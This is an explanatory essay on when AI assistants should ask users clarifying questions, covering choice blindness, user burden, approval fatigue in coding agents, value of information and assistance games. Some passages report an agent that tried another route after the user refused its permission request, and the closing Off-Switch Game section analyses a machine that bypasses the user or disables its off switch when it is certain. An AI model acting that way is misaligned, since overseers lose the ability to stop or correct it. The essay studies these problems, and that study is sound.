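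Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Including everyone who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants were as confident, detailed and emotional when explaining choices they had not made as when explaining their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews with the participants suggested they had not simply been afraid to speak up.

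The researchers call this choice blindness, and it also occurs with products. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), people tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then sampled their choice again after the experimenters had secretly switched the contents. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even for jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

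Choice blindness experiments show that a person's agreement is a weak check on a record of what they chose. If an assistant wrongly notes that a user prefers early trains and says "I've booked the 6:10, since you like an early start", the user may accept this and even explain why early trains are better. Quoting the user's earlier words would at least give them something to check the record against. The experiments don't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. Some of Johansson and colleagues' participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had first picked, such as praising a woman's smile while holding a photograph in which she looked solemn. Most people also have little at stake in a choice between two strangers' faces.

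### What people report well

A user who answers "train or plane?" has to report only a current preference, which is easier than reporting what caused it. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know their own feelings, evaluations and plans better than an observer does.

People can also report what influenced their choices more accurately than Nisbett and Wilson's experiment suggests. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then rated how much each feature had influenced their choices, and the researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained the choices. In two studies of homes, the average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86, while a group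 of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. In a study of films, the correlation was 0.57.

The correlations fell only slightly when the researchers left out participants whose task was easy because they had used only one feature. Participants could also have worked out the weights by remembering their own choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people seem to know something about their preferences that their choices alone don't reveal.

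Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the features, for example whether they had considered all of them or only the most important. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. The conditions favoured accurate reports, because the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. They also supplied the list of features, which a traveller talking to an assistant would not have.

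Morris and colleagues compared people's reports with choices they had already made, but an assistant needs to know whether what people say predicts what they will do next. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data on 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of an AI response mattered to them and then rated responses from 21 language models. People who valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that other people considered strong on it. But they did not give higher ratings to responses that scored well on text measures meant to represent that quality. Similarly, a traveller may be right that comfort matters to them, but an assistant could still be wrong to assume they want first class.

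Choosing between examples can communicate a preference better than describing it. In Ellis and Huang's experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), as few as two of a person's choices predicted their other choices as well as instructions they had written for an AI. Ellis and Huang attribute this largely to how hard it is to put preferences into words. When people could decide which method to use, they often picked the less accurate one. An assistant can apply this result by asking the user to choose between two real itineraries rather than to describe their ideal trip.

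### What experiments with AI have found

Wu tested choice blindness in people who compare AI responses, a kind of feedback that developers use to train language models. Fifty people each chose the better response in 20 pairs. After four of each person's choices, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They reported 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected response, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet.

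Nobody swaps the responses in ordinary feedback work, so the experiment does not mean that 91% of such feedback is wrong. The participants were also judging unfamiliar text for pay, not saying what they wanted for themselves. But Wu cites research by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in which simple changes to wording or display shifted the preferences people gave in this kind of work. That is closer to the problem an assistant faces, since it has to choose how to word every question.

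Clarifying questions can also affect how carefully people check the recommendations that follow. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as planning a trip to New York, each with three firm requirements. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences and followed their answers, while for the other half it picked those details at random without asking. Every participant saw one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one.

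| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because recommendations based on people's answers suited them better. But people also accepted more of the flawed ones. After questions, they accepted 60% of recommendations with a flaw in something the assistant had asked about and 43% of those with a flaw elsewhere. The group without questions accepted 39%, so most of the increase came from topics the assistant had asked about. For example, a user who has just told an assistant that they prefer a direct train may not notice that the direct train it found arrives after their meeting starts.

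Zheng and colleagues measured how people checked recommendations, not whether the questions changed what they wanted. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) did measure a change in preferences, but as a result of using AI rather than being asked questions. People talked to an AI for 28 days, and the share who would rather discuss personal matters with an AI than with a person rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. It rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned to personal conversations and hardly changed among those assigned to other topics. People in the personal conversations may have discovered that they liked confiding in an AI or may have grown used to it, and the change in their answers doesn't show which.

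None of these experiments tests whether users want different things after an assistant asks a leading question instead of a neutral one. The evidence from AI covers choice blindness, reduced checking and changes after long use. The idea that asking users for a price instead of a choice would reverse their preferences is still based on older experiments with gambles.

### A bad question and a better one

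Suppose an assistant asks a user in Brussels, "You'll want to get there early, so shall I book the 6:10 with a change in Paris on a semi-flex fare?" The question is leading and leaves out later trains, flights and travelling the evening before. The user may not know what a semi-flex fare allows, or that changing trains in Paris usually means crossing the city between two stations. The user may also say "OK" because it is the quickest way to finish.

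A better version would be: "Do you have to be in Lyon by a particular time? If not, would you prefer a direct train from six to ten for €120, or one from nine to two for €70 that involves crossing Paris by metro? If you'd rather fly, or don't mind, just say so." (The times and fares are invented.) The first question lets the user mention the meeting at ten, which the assistant didn't know about and so couldn't have listed as an option. The second gives each train an advantage and a drawback, as Zheng and colleagues did with the options in their questions, so that the wording favours neither.

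The better question takes longer to read (see the next section), but its answer is stronger evidence of what the user wants. Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% probability that the user wants the early train. A user who wants it says "OK" to the first question 90% of the time, and one who doesn't says "OK" 70% of the time, just to move on. By Bayes' rule, an "OK" raises the probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56%. If the assistant wrongly assumes that users who don't want the early train would say "OK" only 10% of the time, it will put the probability at 90%.

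If people can answer "I don't mind", an assistant can tell indifference from a preference. Having that option should also keep the assistant from mistaking a hurried reply for a lasting preference and using it to plan the next trip.

### Recognising a preference in a draft

Users can't usefully answer some questions until they have learnt more. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole, and so can't say how much they want. The paper uses a framework from economics to divide a product's features into three types. People can state a preference about "search" features, such as price, as soon as they are asked. They need to see examples to form a preference about "experience" features, and they need an explanation for "credence" features, such as the difference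 between two fabrics. For the trip to Lyon, the arrival time is probably a search feature, the layout of a hotel room an experience feature, and the conditions of a semi-flex fare a credence feature.

To test this, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. The type of help they asked for depended on the person as well as the feature, so an assistant can't use one fixed list of which help to offer for each feature. The study was small, and it counted any preference that participants wrote down, without checking whether they would stick to it or like the sweater.

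Saracay and colleagues also tested five language models as shopping assistants, with simulated users who learn about features in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given the user's full preferences. When it had to talk to the user first, the user ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. Sometimes the assistant recommended the right item, but the user hadn't learnt enough to recognise it or the description left out the features that mattered. Because the researchers programmed the users to need examples and explanations, these figures don't measure how often real shoppers need them.

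A draft can reveal a preference that the assistant would not have thought to ask about, because the user can react to any detail in it. Someone with a full day of meetings may see "return train 21:40" in a draft itinerary and realise that they would rather stay the night. If asked a minute earlier whether they needed a hotel, they might have said no, because they had not yet pictured the journey home.

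But users can react only to what the draft includes, and a single draft may shape what they want as well as reveal it. Two drafts that differ in an important way, such as a day trip and an overnight stay, make it clearer that there is a choice. Users are also better at judging whether they like an itinerary than at catching every mistake in it. Zheng and colleagues' participants could see the requirements beside each recommendation, and even those who had answered no questions accepted 39% of the flawed recommendations unchanged. If the user has said they must arrive by ten, the assistant should check the arrival time before showing them the draft.

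## What does asking cost the user?

Answering a relevant question takes a few seconds if the user is still in the conversation. A question is much more burdensome if it interrupts other work, holds up a task that was supposed to run on its own, or has nothing to do with what the user wants. Acting without asking also creates work for the user, who then has to check the result and correct it.

User burden is the time, attention and effort that questions and corrections require from the user. It has several parts, which don't all affect the same people.

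| Cost | How to measure it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and answering | Seconds per question | The user |
| Interruption | Time needed to get back into other work | The user, and an employer who pays for that time |
| Mental effort | The user's rating of how demanding the exchange was | The user |
| Delay | Time the assistant spends waiting for an answer | Anyone who needs the result |
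| Abandonment | Share of users who give up before the task is done | The user, and the company that loses a customer |
| Disclosure | What the answer reveals, and to whom | The user, and anyone the answer mentions |
| Checking and correcting | Time between the first result and one the user accepts | The user, and anyone else who reviews the work |

The hardest burden to measure is how much private information the user has to disclose, which depends heavily on how the question is worded. If an assistant booking a train asks why the user has to be in Lyon by ten, an honest answer may reveal a hospital appointment. To book the train, it only needs to ask what time they have to arrive. Inferring the answer isn't necessarily more private, since an assistant that reads the user's calendar to avoid asking will see the appointment and everything else there.

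### Questions that leave users worse off

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search the web for information on assigned topics. Some used a plain search page, and others saw clarifying questions with clickable answers above the results. For someone researching the city of Bellevue, Washington, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" and a poor one was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

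| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Length of session | Relevant results found per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 67 seconds | 1.7 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 69 seconds | 1.9 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 90 seconds | 2.0 |
| One with every search, of any quality | 3.17 to 3.32 | 102 to 109 seconds | 1.2 to 1.4 |

People who saw only poor questions were less satisfied than people who saw none, and a question with every search made sessions longer and less productive. The researchers did not report the differences in satisfaction or session length as statistically significant, so the table is suggestive at best. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, supports the same conclusion. Good questions improved satisfaction and search performance, but poor and middling ones did harm, so users may be better off with no question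 than with a middling one. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* adds that specific questions work better than generic ones, and that short, ambiguous searches benefit most.

A poor question also affects what comes after it. In the 89-person study, people who had just seen one tended to spend less time on the next page of results, even if the next question was good.

People will answer quite a lot of questions if they can see the point. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), participants looking for a particular product answered between 11 and 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, though some gave up because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. But 12 to 17% of their answers contradicted the product's description. If someone gets each answer wrong 15% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that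 fifteen answers are all correct is about 9%. A long questionnaire therefore takes up the user's time and can still leave the assistant with a wrong idea of what they want.

### Interruptions and delays

In a chat, the user is usually already paying attention when the assistant asks a question. But with an agent, an assistant that works through many steps by itself, the user has often moved on to something else.

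For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. The participants found it hard to predict how long a task would take, and one said it could be "within five seconds, or like an hour". Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven mentioned their phone or social media. Ten often watched the agent to catch its mistakes, which tended to feel like a waste of time.

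Psychologists call the time it takes to pick up an interrupted task the resumption lag, and usually treat it as the main burden of an interruption. Pu and colleagues point out that people who turn to other work while an agent runs also have to monitor it, since it may finish, get stuck or ask something at any moment. The possibility of a question takes up some attention even if the agent never asks one.

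Interruptions disrupt people least at natural breaks in their work. Liu, Draxler and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of help in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*. In their study, 32 people filled in online surveys while a language model offered to explain difficult items. Participants gave better answers and had a better experience when the help was timed to fit their mental state than when it came at random or deliberately mistimed moments. The model offered help rather than asking for it, so this is only indirect evidence about clarifying questions.

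A question can also stop the work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses, the programs that carry out a model's actions, and found that four wait for approval with no time limit. Suppose a user starts a 30-minute job and goes to lunch for an hour, and the agent stops after two minutes to ask something. Answering takes five seconds, but the user comes back to find 28 minutes of work still to do.

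Asking everything at the start avoids this, because the user is still there. It may also lead to better work. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), agents built software for clients who had given incomplete requirements. Some agents had to finish their questions before writing any code, while others could keep asking as they worked. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first, and 7 only when the agent could keep asking. With the other model, the numbers were 29 and 3. A likely reason is that agents are bad at working late answers into code they have already written. But some questions arise only during the work, such as when an agent booking a trip finds that every hotel near the station is full.

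An agent can sometimes show users its choices without requiring an answer. Pu and colleagues built a side panel that lists decisions the agent has made and suggests alternatives, which the user can ignore. The 16 people who tried it felt their attention was less fragmented, and they noticed choices they had never specified in their requests. They also rated the work as more mentally demanding, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to the task.

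### Yes or no, a list, or free text

A yes-or-no question is quick to answer but can only test a guess the assistant has already made. A list lets the user compare options, but they have to read it. A free-text answer takes the most effort, but it is the only one of the three that lets the user easily mention something the assistant had not thought of, such as a meeting at ten.

Making questions easier to answer can mean asking more of them. If eight trains are equally likely to suit the user, the system needs at least three yes-or-no questions on average to find the right one, or it can ask the user to pick from a list of all eight. Whether the list is less work depends on how quickly the user can scan it.

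*Agentic Model Predictive Questioning Control in Visual Design* describes A-MPQC, a system that designs web pages and advertising banners and changes the form of its questions as it goes. It plans several questions ahead, revises the plan after each reply and favours questions that take little effort to answer, such as yes-or-no questions. According to Pranav and colleagues, it also adapts to whether the user answers or rejects a question. In experiments, the designs matched what the user wanted better than when the system kept to one form of question, and the estimated effort was lower. But a language model played the user and estimated the effort, so the experiments don't show that real people would find the questions less tiring.

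Some evidence from real behaviour suggests that an assistant could tell when a question is unwelcome. Zou and colleagues trained a model on data from their 89 participants to predict whether someone would click on an answer to a question. It was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% for always predicting that they wouldn't. One of the most useful clues was how long the person's mouse had hovered over earlier questions.

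Whether to ask questions one at a time or together depends on whether the user is still in the chat. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a research assistant with a scoring rule that gives full marks for a message with one question, half marks for two and none for more. They chose this rule to keep questions concise and easy to answer. It makes sense in a live chat, where one answer can make the next question unnecessary, but less sense for someone who has gone back to other work.

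Suppose each answer takes 15 seconds and each return to other work takes a minute. Four separate interruptions take five minutes, while one message with all four questions takes two. If the user is still in the chat, the questions don't interrupt other work, so answering all four together takes one minute. Asking them one at a time may take only 30 seconds, because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary. For example, if the user is booking a trip and says they are coming home the same evening, the AI can skip two questions about hotels.

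### Approving without reading

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Because these requests are frequent and nearly always harmless, people stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

The best figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's programming agent. Users approve 97% of its permission requests. That rate could mean that users aren't reading the requests, or that they are and 97% of the commands are fine. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

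These testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files may be more careful. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked through them quickly from the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it was introducing an automatic check to replace most of the requests. The check blocked 89% of the same commands.

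Bayes' rule shows how little such an approval is worth. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous, and users approve 97% of the safe ones. If they also approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, the chance that an approved command is dangerous is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.864}{0.01 \times 0.864 + 0.99 \times 0.97} \approx 0.9\%$$

Suppose a command has a 1% chance of being dangerous before the user reviews it. After 50 requests, when users catch only 5% of dangerous commands, their approval lowers that chance only to 0.98%. A reviewer who caught 89% of dangerous commands and still approved 97% of safe ones would lower it to about 0.1%. Every request takes the user's time and attention, but by the end of a long session the reviews provide almost no protection.

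The way agents present their requests adds to the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask "Allow this action?" with no further detail, and others that show only the raw command, which most people can't interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. The user's review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files.

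Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had turned down several requests, but the agent then tried another way, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

People are more critical when they have something substantial to judge. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans contain more to disagree with, so closer attention from users may explain only part of the difference. But one request that shows what an agent plans to do gives the user a chance to redirect it, and takes less of their time than fifty requests about single commands.

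### The cost of not asking

When an assistant doesn't ask, the user has to find its wrong guesses. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, 57% said they watch an agent's output and step in when needed. One complained of spending more time "explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". The developers mostly wanted agents to check in at points where they had seen agents go wrong before. A wrong guess can also make work for other people, such as colleagues who have to review code that nobody wanted.

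A wrong guess does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. Luo and colleagues note that users can correct a chat reply immediately, whereas a research agent may spend 30 minutes on the wrong reading of a request before anyone notices. But some corrections don't mean the agent should have asked. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real programming sessions, a user asked an agent to update a README, the file that introduces a project. The agent started installing software, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The request was already clear, so a clarifying question would only have annoyed the user more.

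The number of questions is a poor measure of the burden on the user. In Pranav and colleagues' image study, people answered fewer questions per image from a specially trained assistant than from an untrained one (2.81 against 4.90). They exchanged more words with the trained assistant (267 against 195) but finished sooner (440 seconds against 534).

Time alone can also be a misleading measure. Zheng and colleagues' participants took 60 seconds to decide what to change in a recommendation if the assistant had first asked them two questions, and 81 seconds if it hadn't. Including the shorter reading time, the questions saved about 46 seconds per recommendation, not counting the time spent answering them. But participants would have needed some of that time to notice a mistake. Whether a question is worth asking also depends on the work that follows the answer. If an assistant books the wrong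 hotel without asking anything, the user may spend an hour on the phone getting the money back.

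## When is a question worth asking?

A question is worth asking if the expected improvement from having the answer outweighs the burden the question places on the user. That improvement, called the value of information, is the expected result of the best action after the answer minus the expected result of the best action now. It depends on how unsure the assistant is, how bad a mistake would be, whether the user could correct it, and whether any answer would change what the assistant does.

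The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed it in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, showed how to put a number on removing or reducing an uncertainty by considering probabilities and economic consequences together. Pranav and colleagues write the value of a clarifying question as

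$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the question, $o$ is the user's answer, and $U(y)$ is the value of a result $y$ to the user. The term after the minus sign is the value of acting on the best guess now. To calculate the term before it, the assistant finds the best action for each possible answer and averages the values of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is.

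### A worked example

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that "book me a trip to Lyon for Thursday" means leaving on Thursday (intent A) and a 30% chance that it means being in Lyon by Thursday morning (intent B). The right booking is worth 10 points to the user, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1 point. All these figures are invented.

If the assistant is 70% sure of intent A and books for it without asking, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. If it asks and the user answers correctly, it always makes the right booking and scores 10 points, minus 1 for asking, which leaves 9. The answer raises the expected score by 3 points and asking subtracts only 1, so the assistant should ask. If it were 90% sure, booking without asking would also score 9, and the two choices would be equally good.

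The recommendation changes with the consequences of a mistake:

| Probability of intent A | If the booking is wrong | Acting now | Asking first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | It is worth 0 | 7 | 9 | Ask |
| 70% | The user corrects it at a cost of 2 | 9.4 | 9 | Act |
| 95% | It is worth 0 | 9.5 | 9 | Act |
| 95% | It is irreversible and worth −20 | 8.5 | 9 | Ask |

In the second row, the user ends up with the right booking either way but loses 2 points to a correction 30% of the time, so acting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. In the last row, acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. The assistant should therefore ask when it is 95% sure but a mistake would mean a non-refundable ticket, and act when it is only 70% sure but a mistake would be easy to fix.

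One formula covers all four rows. If $p$ is the probability of the best guess, $L$ is how much worse a wrong guess is than a right one, and $c$ is the cost of a question that the user answers correctly, the assistant should ask when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

Asking is better than guessing when the likeliest intent has a probability below $1 - c/L$, where $c$ is the loss from asking and $L$ is the loss from a mistake. If asking loses 1 point, this break-even probability is 90% when a mistake loses 10 points, about 97% when it loses 30, and 50% when a correction limits the loss to 2. With only two possible intents, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50%, so asking is never better when a correction limits the loss to 2.

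With realistic numbers, the break-even point can be much higher or lower. If the wrong ticket would take an hour to sort out and the question takes 20 seconds, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.4% sure. But if the user is at lunch and the question would hold up the work for an hour, asking could waste as much time as the mistake. The assistant should then act on its best guess, or do other parts of the job while it waits.

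### Corrections the user doesn't make

The second row of the table assumes that the user notices every wrong booking. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered no questions accepted 39% of flawed recommendations unchanged. If the user in Brussels overlooks mistakes at the same rate, they will correct only 61% of the wrong bookings, and acting is worth 7 + 0.3 × 0.61 × 8, or about 8.5. Asking is worth 9, so it is again the better choice. Acting is better only if the user catches more than five out of six wrong bookings.

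An assistant can also pay to make a mistake correctable, for example by buying a refundable ticket. If a wrong booking would otherwise be worthless, and a refundable ticket lets the user fix it for 2 points, the value of acting without asking rises from 7 to 9.4. Acting is then better than asking as long as the refund option costs less than 0.4 points. That is a small margin, so with these numbers it would often still be better to ask.

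### Answers that may be wrong

Now suppose the user's answer is right only 90% of the time, perhaps because they misread the question. The assistant is again 70% sure of intent A, and a wrong booking is worth 0. If it follows the answer, it makes the right booking 90% of the time, so asking is worth 9 − 1 = 8 points. That is still more than the 7 points from acting without asking, but the break-even probability falls from 90% to 80%.

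Asking gains nothing when the assistant is already more than 90% sure of the user's intent, because it would make the same booking whatever the user said. If it is 95% sure of intent A and the user answers "B", for example, Bayes' rule still leaves intent A at 68%. This also reverses the recommendation for the non-refundable ticket. The assistant should still book for A after hearing "B", and a single question is worth asking only if the answer is right more than about 98% of the time. When a mistake would be very expensive, the assistant may need to make the question harder to misread, for example by showing the departure date and the arrival time.

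Leaving aside the burden of asking, the value of information is in theory zero or positive, because the assistant can always ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of this result for clarifying questions. They assume that the assistant updates its beliefs correctly and that a question changes only what the assistant knows, not which actions are available or how good they are.

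Both assumptions can fail in practice. If users answer correctly 60% of the time and the assistant treats every answer as certain, it will make the right booking 60% of the time, compared with 70% if it had guessed. A question can also lead users to check the result less carefully, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, so that any remaining mistakes do more harm.

### Doing nothing, asking or acting

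An assistant may have to decide whether someone wants help at all before it works out what they want. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies decision theory to this problem. It lists twelve principles for programs in which either the user or the software can take the initiative. They include considering uncertainty about the user's goals, weighing the downside of "bothering a user needlessly", and limiting the damage from poor guesses.

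Horvitz's example is LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected value of acting is

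$$p \cdot u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\cdot u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

The same kind of formula gives the values of asking and of doing nothing. Suppose the six possible outcomes have these invented values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | User wants the service | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Doing nothing is best when the probability is below 30%, asking is best between 30% and 87.5%, and acting is best above that. A program can store these two thresholds and compare each new probability with them instead of repeating the calculation. LookOut let users set the values of the outcomes or choose the thresholds directly.

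The thresholds should change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on other work, so the program should need a higher probability before it acts. If the user is in a hurry and inaction would harm them more, the threshold for acting should be lower.

LookOut could also take less ambitious actions. When it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. Horvitz calls this "doing less" but doing it correctly. Similarly, an assistant that can't decide between two trains could find a hotel that suits both and buy the ticket later. Asking immediately is then less valuable, because a wrong guess would do less harm.

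### Why reducing uncertainty is not enough

Many systems choose questions by expected information gain, which measures how much an answer is likely to reduce uncertainty. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, define it in terms of entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. In the notation of this section, it is

$$\text{EIG}(a) = H(\theta \mid h) - \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\big[H(\theta \mid h, a, o)\big]$$

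$H(\theta \mid h)$ is the entropy of the assistant's belief about the user's intent $\theta$. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and the entropy falls as one of them becomes more likely. The formula does not include what the assistant will do with the answer.

Suppose the assistant can ask the user about their seat or about what they mean by "Thursday". The railway assigns seats automatically, and the assistant can't change them.

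| Question | Current belief | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you prefer a window or an aisle seat?" | 50% / 50% | 1 bit | 0 points |
| "Do you want to leave on Thursday, or arrive by Thursday morning?" | 70% / 30% | 0.88 bits | 3 points |

An assistant that maximises expected information gain will ask about the seat even though the answer won't change the booking it makes.

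A designer could remove this error by leaving seats out of the definition of intent. But the details that do affect the booking would still differ in importance. An even choice between two almost identical trains gives one bit of uncertainty, while a 5% chance of buying the wrong non-refundable ticket gives only about 0.29 bits.

Expected information gain works better when nearly everything the assistant could learn about the intent affects the result. Deng and colleagues trained a model to ask questions that made the user's true goal more predictable. It raised the success rate of agents serving simulated customers by 3.7% over agents with no such help, while adding only 0.3 steps per task on average. (A later section covers how such training works.)

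Some systems keep asking questions until their uncertainty falls below a fixed threshold. A weakness of this approach is that the threshold doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be or on whether the user could easily correct it.

### Assistance games

A machine has a reason to ask what a user wants only if it treats the user's preferences as uncertain. Assistance games make this uncertainty part of the machine's objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a machine. The person knows the reward function, while the machine starts with only probabilities for the possible ones. At each step, both players see the current situation, choose an action and then see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, set by the person's reward function.

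In an assistance game, the person and the machine share a reward, so the person benefits from teaching and the machine benefits from learning, without a programmer having to reward either separately. Asking a question brings no reward by itself, but it is worth asking if the answer improves the machine's later choices enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to make coffee. If it only watches someone make a cup efficiently, it will not learn what to do when the pot stays on the hotplate too long. In an assistance game, the person might stop to explain this, and the robot might ask what an unfamiliar button does.

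Another example shows how people may change their behaviour to be understood. A person makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples. A machine watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Acting alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A machine that assumes they have a clear preference would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8.

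If the person makes one of each, their own items are worth 1.00 point. But a machine that interprets this as near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50 points. The person gives up 0.04 points on their own items and gains 3.2 on the machine's. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for this choice, because it assumes that people act as if no one were learning from them.

Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine has to plan for everything it might learn. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that several earlier studies used simple grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible reward functions, while its own environment has about 10<sup>400</sup>. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both the person and the assistant to learn near-optimal behaviour in repeated games.

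### Why uncertainty makes a machine accept correction

The same four researchers used a smaller game to study when a machine would let someone stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a machine is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a person, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the machine off. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

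$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. Someone who always judges correctly will allow good actions and stop bad ones. Waiting then never does worse than acting or switching off, and it does better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either way.

The non-refundable ticket from the worked example fits this game. The machine assigns a 95% probability to the purchase being worth 10 and a 5% probability to it being worth −20, so acting has an expected value of 8.5. If it proposes the purchase and the user always rejects the wrong ticket, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Letting the user stop the machine therefore adds 1 point, before subtracting anything for the time the user spends deciding. The user's refusal is valuable because it gives the machine information it lacked.

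This incentive disappears if the machine becomes certain that the ticket is right, because it then expects to gain nothing from giving the user a veto. If it also thinks the user might reject the ticket by mistake, it expects waiting to do harm and will prefer to bypass the user, even if its certainty is unjustified.

Asking is also worth less when the user makes mistakes. Suppose the machine is 95% sure and the user makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the ticket is right or wrong. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.45, slightly less than the 8.5 from buying immediately. Not deferring to the user is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But the calculation gives the same result when the machine wrongly judges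 an adult to be that unreliable.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers need to represent the machine's uncertainty accurately. Making the machine as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem. In simulations, a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence justified was more likely to wait but produced less value for the person. The loss grew with the number of actions the machine could choose from.

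"The Off-Switch Game" assumes that the machine can learn whether an action is good only from the human's decision. The paper points out that a machine with another source of information might disable its off switch, get the information and then decide for itself. An assistant that can read the user's calendar and messages has such sources. Uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to find out what the user wants, but not always a reason to leave the user in control.

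### When the model of the user is wrong

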